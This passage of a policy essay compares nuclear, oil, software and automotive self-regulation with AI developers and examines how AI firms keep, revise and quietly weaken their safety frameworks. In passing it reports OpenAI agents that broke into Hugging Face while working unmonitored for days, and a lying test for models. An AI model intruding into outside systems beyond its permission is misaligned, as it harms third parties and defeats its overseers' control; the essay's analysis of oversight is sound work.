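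The Deepwater Horizon commission also wanted the oil industry to create its own version of INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body. It insisted that this body be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which had a record of opposing safety rules. In 2011 the industry nevertheless put its new Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute. The centre shares lessons, accredits auditors and publishes its members' combined safety figures, but it does not rank companies in front of one another's chief executives.

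The oil industry would have found INPO hard to copy anyway. Nuclear companies run a few known types of reactor at fixed sites, while oil companies move between very different wells, rely on many contractors and have technical secrets to protect. Oil executives also worried that cooperating on safety might expose them to antitrust claims that they were conspiring with competitors.

Companies also formed ventures to contain future blowouts. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports the commission's objection that the equipment could contain only another spill like Deepwater Horizon. The industry had made a similar mistake after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989. Exxon built a thorough safety system for its own operations and tanker transport became safer, but too few of the lessons reached deepwater drilling.

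The United States has had no comparable spill since 2010, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. The previous American offshore blowout of similar notoriety was off Santa Barbara in 1969, so the industry had gone 41 years without one under the old rules.

### Software: Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft could move quickly because it only had to change its own practices. In July and September 2001, the computer worms Code Red and Nimda infected hundreds of thousands of machines running its software. Gartner, a research firm, advised affected businesses to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. On 15 January 2002, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, told staff to put security ahead of new features.

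Microsoft then stopped about 8,500 Windows engineers from developing new code. For around ten weeks, it trained them in security and had them search the existing code for flaws, which cost about $100 million. OpenAI's pause in model training in 2026 was also a response to an embarrassing security failure, but it lasted only two weeks.

Security flaws remained after the halt. In August 2003 the Blaster worm exploited one that was also present in Windows Server 2003, which had been through the security review. In 2004 Microsoft required most of its products to follow a more lasting process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Engineers have to work out how someone might attack a design, run tools that find common coding mistakes, and feed the software malformed data to see if it fails. Security specialists review the product before release.

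By Microsoft's own count, Windows Server 2003 had 24 serious security bulletins, compared with 62 for Windows 2000 over a similar period after release. These figures cover only discovered flaws, but people were probably looking harder by 2003, so the real improvement may have been larger.

The US Navy went further in separating safety reviewers from the people they review. In 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard, and within 54 days the Navy created a safety system called SUBSAFE. The managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved, and a separate safety authority enforces the rules. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about every three years, but it has never lost one that SUBSAFE had certified. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI put its safety teams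 under a leader who is also responsible for research.

### A seat belt without a disaster

Companies sometimes adopt a major safety practice without a disaster. In 1959 Volvo began fitting a seat belt that crosses both the chest and the lap. Road deaths were common, but no single crash prompted the change. Volvo had hired the belt's designer, Nils Bohlin, from the aircraft maker Saab, where he worked on ejection seats. Volvo let its competitors use the design for free.

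Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that Volvo recognised a demand for safety that its rivals had missed. Three years before Volvo introduced its three-point seat belt, Ford had offered seat belts for $9 as part of a safety campaign, but the campaign gave it no edge over Chevrolet. Volvo estimates that seat belts have saved over a million lives. Arbel thinks governments could use tax credits, contracts and awards for safety to encourage an AI company to follow Volvo's example.

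But Volvo's example alone did not spread the practice. American law required seat belts in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore one. Use rose sharply after states made it compulsory. Seat belts also protect the person who buys the car, at a small cost, so Volvo's story is weak evidence about whether an AI company would accept a long pause.

### When has self-regulation worked?

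| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Offshore oil | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon? | 9 months | About a year in Canada, 5 in the US | 6 months for the rules, 11 for the centre | 4 months after Nimda |
| Who led? | Company executives, after a presidential commission's advice | Trade associations | The government, then a trade association | Its chairman |
| Who could punish laggards? | Other executives, the insurer and the NRC | The association, which rarely tried | The government | Its own managers |
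| What did they measure? | How well each plant ran | Each company's progress on the codes | Whether safety systems were in place and in use | Flaws in the code |
| What changed? | Reactors became much more reliable | No clear effect on pollution, disputed effect on accidents | Compulsory safety systems, unknown effect on disasters | Fewer serious flaws in the next server version |

The power to punish seems to matter more than speed to whether these efforts worked. Speed does not explain which ones worked, because the oil industry got new rules sooner than the nuclear industry got INPO. King and Lenox point out that INPO dealt with fewer companies than Responsible Care did, that regulation had reduced competition between nuclear companies, and that the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They suggest that self-regulation needs informed outsiders who can impose penalties.

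*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies three main obstacles to self-regulation. Bad performers may join to hide among good ones (adverse selection), members may promise more than they do (moral hazard), and companies outside may benefit from the better reputation without contributing to it (free riding). INPO avoided all three because every nuclear operator belonged and inspectors could see what each was doing. Certification also brought outside inspectors to Responsible Care, but they checked management systems more than results.

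Self-regulation has gone badly where the government stepped back. In 2004 American financial regulators let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The regulators ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". Federal regulators also left the storage of toxic coal ash to a voluntary plan by electricity companies. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear reactors, which INPO inspected closely, while its coal ash storage received very little inspection.

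These conditions come from only a few cases, and INPO is the only industry body among them with a strong claim to success. Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar view from the history of consumer products and energy. They recommended that governments draw on companies' expertise but have independent parties verify the companies' safety claims.

### How AI compares

Like nuclear power, AI has few companies, with about a dozen frontier developers compared with INPO's 22 members. AI developers also share a reputation to some extent. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the European Commission questioned Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But their reputations are less closely tied than those of nuclear companies were. Three Mile Island helped stop the American nuclear industry from expanding for three decades, while no AI incident has yet stopped AI companies from growing.

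Competition is a larger difference. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so they could let each other's engineers inspect their plants without risking the loss of customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn secrets worth billions of dollars. Nuclear companies have continued to share safety information even where they now compete, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report. This suggests that an established safety body can survive competition, but doesn't show that rivals could create one.

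AI has no inspector comparable to INPO either. METR's visit to OpenAI after the break-in took 18 person-days, compared with 200 for an INPO team of 20 working on site for ten days. METR was also studying one incident, while INPO regularly examines how a whole plant works. OpenAI's later agreements with METR and three other organisations bring AI closer to regular inspection, but each developer can still choose who examines it and on what terms.

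AI developers also have no common insurer that sees their safety grades and sets prices accordingly. Such an insurer could cover losses that developers bear themselves, such as having to stop research after a security failure. It would have trouble setting prices, though, because there have been few serious incidents and models change quickly. It would also do little about harm to outsiders unless developers were liable for it.

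Regulators are beginning to take on a role in AI like the one the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has in nuclear power. The European Union, for instance, can fine developers. But American law requires a licence to operate a nuclear plant and doesn't require one to train or release an AI model.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the forum supports a fund for independent safety research and that its members have a voluntary agreement to share information. The forum has published very little about how the sharing works.

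The forum is much more like Responsible Care than INPO. It has announced no inspections, grades or penalties for its members, and no regulator or insurer backs it. Unlike Responsible Care, it doesn't seem to attract the worst performers, since all six members have published a safety framework. Its problem is that many weaker performers are not members. Felstead's list of members did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

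The break-in gave outsiders a rare look at how well developers were sharing information. OpenAI and Anthropic both belonged to the forum, but Anthropic said it began searching its own tests because of OpenAI's public disclosure. The forum may have shared useful details privately, but there is no public evidence that it warned members before OpenAI's disclosure.

INPO requires more of its members, who must share their most urgent reports within six working days of discovering a problem. INPO analyses these events and issues recommendations, the most important of which are compulsory, and its inspectors check whether each plant has acted on them. Under the same deadline, OpenAI would have had to report its alert of 27 June by about 7 July, four days before its agents began breaking into Hugging Face. But OpenAI did not recognise the alert as serious, so the deadline would not have helped. A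 good reporting rule would therefore have to list specific warning signs, such as an agent reaching the internet when it should not, and require a report even when staff think the problem is minor.

Antitrust law makes stronger cooperation harder. Felstead explains that courts or regulators might see an agreement to pause as competitors restricting their output. Fear of an investigation, he adds, can deter companies even if they would probably win. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to clarify what safety cooperation they would allow. Felstead proposes new guidance and legal protection for companies that work together on safety.

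Some of INPO's methods carry less antitrust risk than a joint pause. The forum could hire independent inspectors who keep trade secrets confidential, and have them report safety failures to every member's chief executive. It could also make inspection a condition of membership. But a company can leave the forum, and unlike a nuclear operator that left INPO, it would not have to answer to an insurer.

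## Whether adopted practices are carried out and kept

AI developers have no equivalent of the inspectors who check whether nuclear plants follow their procedures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have rarely checked whether developers follow their safety frameworks, partly because no standard external audit exists. Most of the evidence therefore comes from what the companies publish. Researchers have used it to assess whether companies can show they kept a pledge, how much they promise in their frameworks, and how those promises change.

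### Sixteen companies and a White House pledge

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

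*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

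The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its detailed results. The averages differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, has 0% in one place and 100% in another. Both are lower than the averages for the other seven commitments. The highest average was 92%, for marking AI-generated content, but companies that made no audio or image models got full marks automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

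A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with good but undisclosed security could still score badly. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a detailed description of a company's defences might help a thief. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to earn two of the three points for security, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

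High scores can also be misleading. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption makes some child sexual exploitation on its platforms impossible to detect. The study also has no earlier scores for comparison, so it cannot show how much of this work the companies would have done without the pledge.

### How much the frameworks promise

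Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a framework less credit for saying a company "may" do something than for saying it "will".

Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54%, so a company with the median score could triple it by making commitments that its competitors had already made.

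Some of those promises may be easy to make because the company does not expect to have to keep them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. G42, for example, scored 90% on external audits because it promised one every year. It came third overall, but the researchers' organisation had helped write G42's framework.

Many frameworks lacked arrangements that would help a company notice it was breaking its own rules. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk.

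The benchmark is deliberately demanding. AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that took other industries decades. A more serious limitation is that a company's score doesn't depend on whether it keeps its promises. xAI promised to share the results of its safety tests, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

### How the promises change

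*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. Zhu called a change material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Changing "will" to "may" counted as material, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength did not.

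Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened or removed the commitment or moved it to another document. These 230 changes make up about 48% of all material changes when the 173 new commitments are included.

Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it loosened a commitment in one way and tightened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%. Every change counts equally, so dropping a pledge to pause counts the same as reviewing a policy every twelve months instead of every six. The results show that companies tended to loosen their old promises, but not whether the frameworks as a whole became weaker.

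### The silent revision rate

Companies usually publish some account of a revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn about each material change, and sorted the changes into three groups:

- A is the number announced, meaning that the account identifies the change and its direction.
- P is the number partially announced, meaning that the account mentions the subject but not what happened to it.
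- S is the number the account does not identify at all.

Microsoft's move from six-monthly to yearly reviews was partially announced, because its changelog mentioned only "adjusting" the schedule. With M = A + P + S, the silent revision rate has two versions:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

The strict rate treats a vague mention as silence, and the lenient rate treats it as disclosure.

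OpenAI made 42 material changes to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The twelve-item changelog fully announced 18 of them, including the new clause on careless rivals, partially announced 14, and omitted 10. The share left unannounced was therefore 24% (10 of 42), or 57% (24 of 42) counting the partially announced changes. In one unannounced change, the new version left third-party testing to OpenAI's discretion, although OpenAI had previously promised to keep enabling access for external researchers and governments.

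| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakenings among changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
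| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Across these eight revisions, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu could not calculate a rate for them. If we count xAI's 88 material changes as silent, the overall rates rise to 71% and 43%.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides a document. Changelogs tend to describe themes, so counting one commitment as three makes a company look more secretive. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

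A company can avoid the problem by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic did this for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest one, made in February 2026. California and the EU require companies to explain revisions, but neither requires the list of each change that Zhu recommends.

### AI coders and the question of intent

A Claude model first classified the 710 changes using written rules, and Zhu then checked 244 of them individually. As a further test, two other Claude models classified a sample of 50. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. Their agreement on announcements was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.

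The lenient rate is especially sensitive to these judgements. After repeat runs produced disagreements, Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, and the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so it deserves more confidence. Only Zhu checked the classifications by hand, and the models used, which come from one family, may make the same mistakes. Anthropic makes those models and is also one of the companies in the study, although the results are not favorable to it.

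Even if a changelog clearly omits a change, that does not prove the company meant to hide it. The people who write a changelog describe the changes they had in mind, and they may overlook how rewriting a section changed individual sentences.

The direction of the changes is only weak evidence of motive. On the strict reading, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a gap that could easily be chance. Companies therefore mentioned the subjects of both kinds of change about equally often, but were vaguer about the weakenings. They may have been embarrassed, or the writers may have been more interested in the new measures.

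### Disputes over broken rules

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, and the company said it was activating the associated safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting the safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

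OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability, according to Brittney Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project (*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). If so, the company was relying on an exception even though it could not reliably check whether the exception applied.

The dispute resumed after the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents reportedly worked on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not monitored the models' reasoning during those tests. This supports Johnson's complaint about OpenAI's practice, but does not establish what the framework required.

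Johnson also thought the models had reached the "Critical" threshold, though he conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in the break-in were severe enough. Vague wording gives a company some room to decide whether it has broken a rule.

xAI had a much clearer rule. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. Zhu found that in June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk and gave no public explanation.

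Google's case is less clear. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when a model becomes materially more capable. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations applied, then said it had also run additional ones. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, so Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model. Google may have run the tests but been slow to publish them.

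The Midas Project campaigns on these issues and looks for violations, so its cases can't be used to estimate how often companies comply. They do show that companies interpret their rules in their own favor when a launch is at stake.

### Normalisation of deviance

A safety practice can weaken gradually without anyone deciding to abandon it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. People depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure begins to seem normal, which makes the next departure look acceptable by comparison.

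*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts how this happened at NASA. Engineers had seen on earlier flights that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the erosion seemed less alarming. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers from Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, warned that freezing weather might make the seals fail. Managers overruled them. Challenger launched the next day and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people aboard.

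NASA mistakenly treated a run of successful launches as strong evidence of safety. The Challenger disaster happened on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. Even if every launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the programme would have had about a 38% chance of completing the first 24 safely. Schedule pressure made the mistake worse, because engineers now had to prove that a launch was dangerous, when earlier they would have had to prove it was safe.

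Barkett and colleagues also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019. To compete quickly with a new Airbus model, Boeing put larger engines on an old design and added software to compensate for the change in handling. The software was originally meant to act only in rare situations. Boeing gradually gave it more power over the aircraft, while letting it rely on a single sensor, and judged each step acceptable. In both crashes, faulty sensor readings caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly.

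Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the American aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers overruled some of their own engineers. Vaughan's theory fits the 737 MAX less well than it fits Challenger, because Boeing had not seen the same fault over years of flights that ended safely.

### Does the theory fit AI?

Barkett and colleagues argue that four conditions behind these disasters are present at AI companies: pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, warnings that don't reach the people in charge, and weak independent oversight. Examples of each are easy to find. But the paper starts from organisations that had disasters, so it can't show how many other organisations worked under the same conditions without a disaster.

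Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof". One would expect researchers to leave and policies to loosen if AI companies were drifting towards disaster, but also if they were learning and adapting. Barkett and colleagues add that AI companies are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, but doubt that awareness is enough.

They propose checking whether companies' policy revisions follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or competitive events such as a rival's launch, which would suggest drift. Zhu's data could help, but rivals release models so often that almost any revision will follow a launch. Some revisions would also fit both explanations. Anthropic explained its February 2026 revision partly by competition and partly by what it had learned from its tests.

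The strongest AI example of normalisation may be OpenAI's decision to continue testing despite repeated warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. But this lasted weeks, compared with years at NASA, and OpenAI's leaders misunderstood a warning, which is different from getting used to it. OpenAI also became stricter after the break-in, so drift can be reversed. Caution may fade again, though, as it did in drug companies after serious errors.

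### Decoupling

Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's displayed policy and its actual conduct. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal rules because outsiders expect them, while daily work goes on separately. A company may never carry out its policy, or may stop following it when the staff responsible leave or a deadline approaches. The policy stays on the website because removing it would attract attention.

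People in a company where deviance has become normal think they are being careful. They need colleagues who are independent enough to challenge them and have enough authority to stop a launch. In a decoupled company, some people may know that nobody follows the policy, so an outside audit of daily work would help more.

The Future of Life Institute concluded in its summer 2026 index that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not reliably reflect their companies' safety practices. xAI's missing model card for Grok 4 is consistent with decoupling, since the company's promise remained in place while its practice differed. But one missing document could also result from a delay or an oversight, and outsiders would need internal records to identify the cause.

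A law that punishes companies for breaking their own policies may not prevent decoupling. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law. Gallagher describes it as much less detailed than the company's voluntary scaling policy and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could therefore comply fully with the framework, which has legal force, while neglecting the scaling policy.

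### When loosening a rule is reasonable

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping pledges to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Stelling and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that a company may loosen a rule because it has learned that the rule was poorly designed, and may strengthen its private practice while simplifying the public document.

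Meta's old framework said "Do not release" for a model that reached the high-risk threshold, but it also told staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level. The 2026 revision allows release if strong evidence shows that safeguards have reduced the risk to that level. Zhu counts this as a weakening, and it does give Meta more freedom, but refusing to release the model would achieve little if the safeguards work. Meta announced the change in its changelog and added 57 other commitments in the same revision.

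Anthropic's old policy required a full assessment when a model became notably more capable or six months of improvements had built up. The 2026 version instead requires risk reports every three to six months. Zhu counts this as a weakening too. A fixed schedule is easier for outsiders to check, but a model could improve a great deal between reports.

A change to a safety rule is more likely to be a correction if the company explains it, replaces the old rule with something about as protective, and makes the change before the rule constrains it. xAI's removal of its limit on lying meets none of these conditions. Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard in May 2025 is harder to judge. The company published a marked-up copy, but it made the change in the same month it first had to meet the standard.

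A company's private practice can be better than its published promises, as when OpenAI monitored training runs before its written requirements covered them. It can also be worse, and the public may find out only if the company reports it, as OpenAI did after the break-in.
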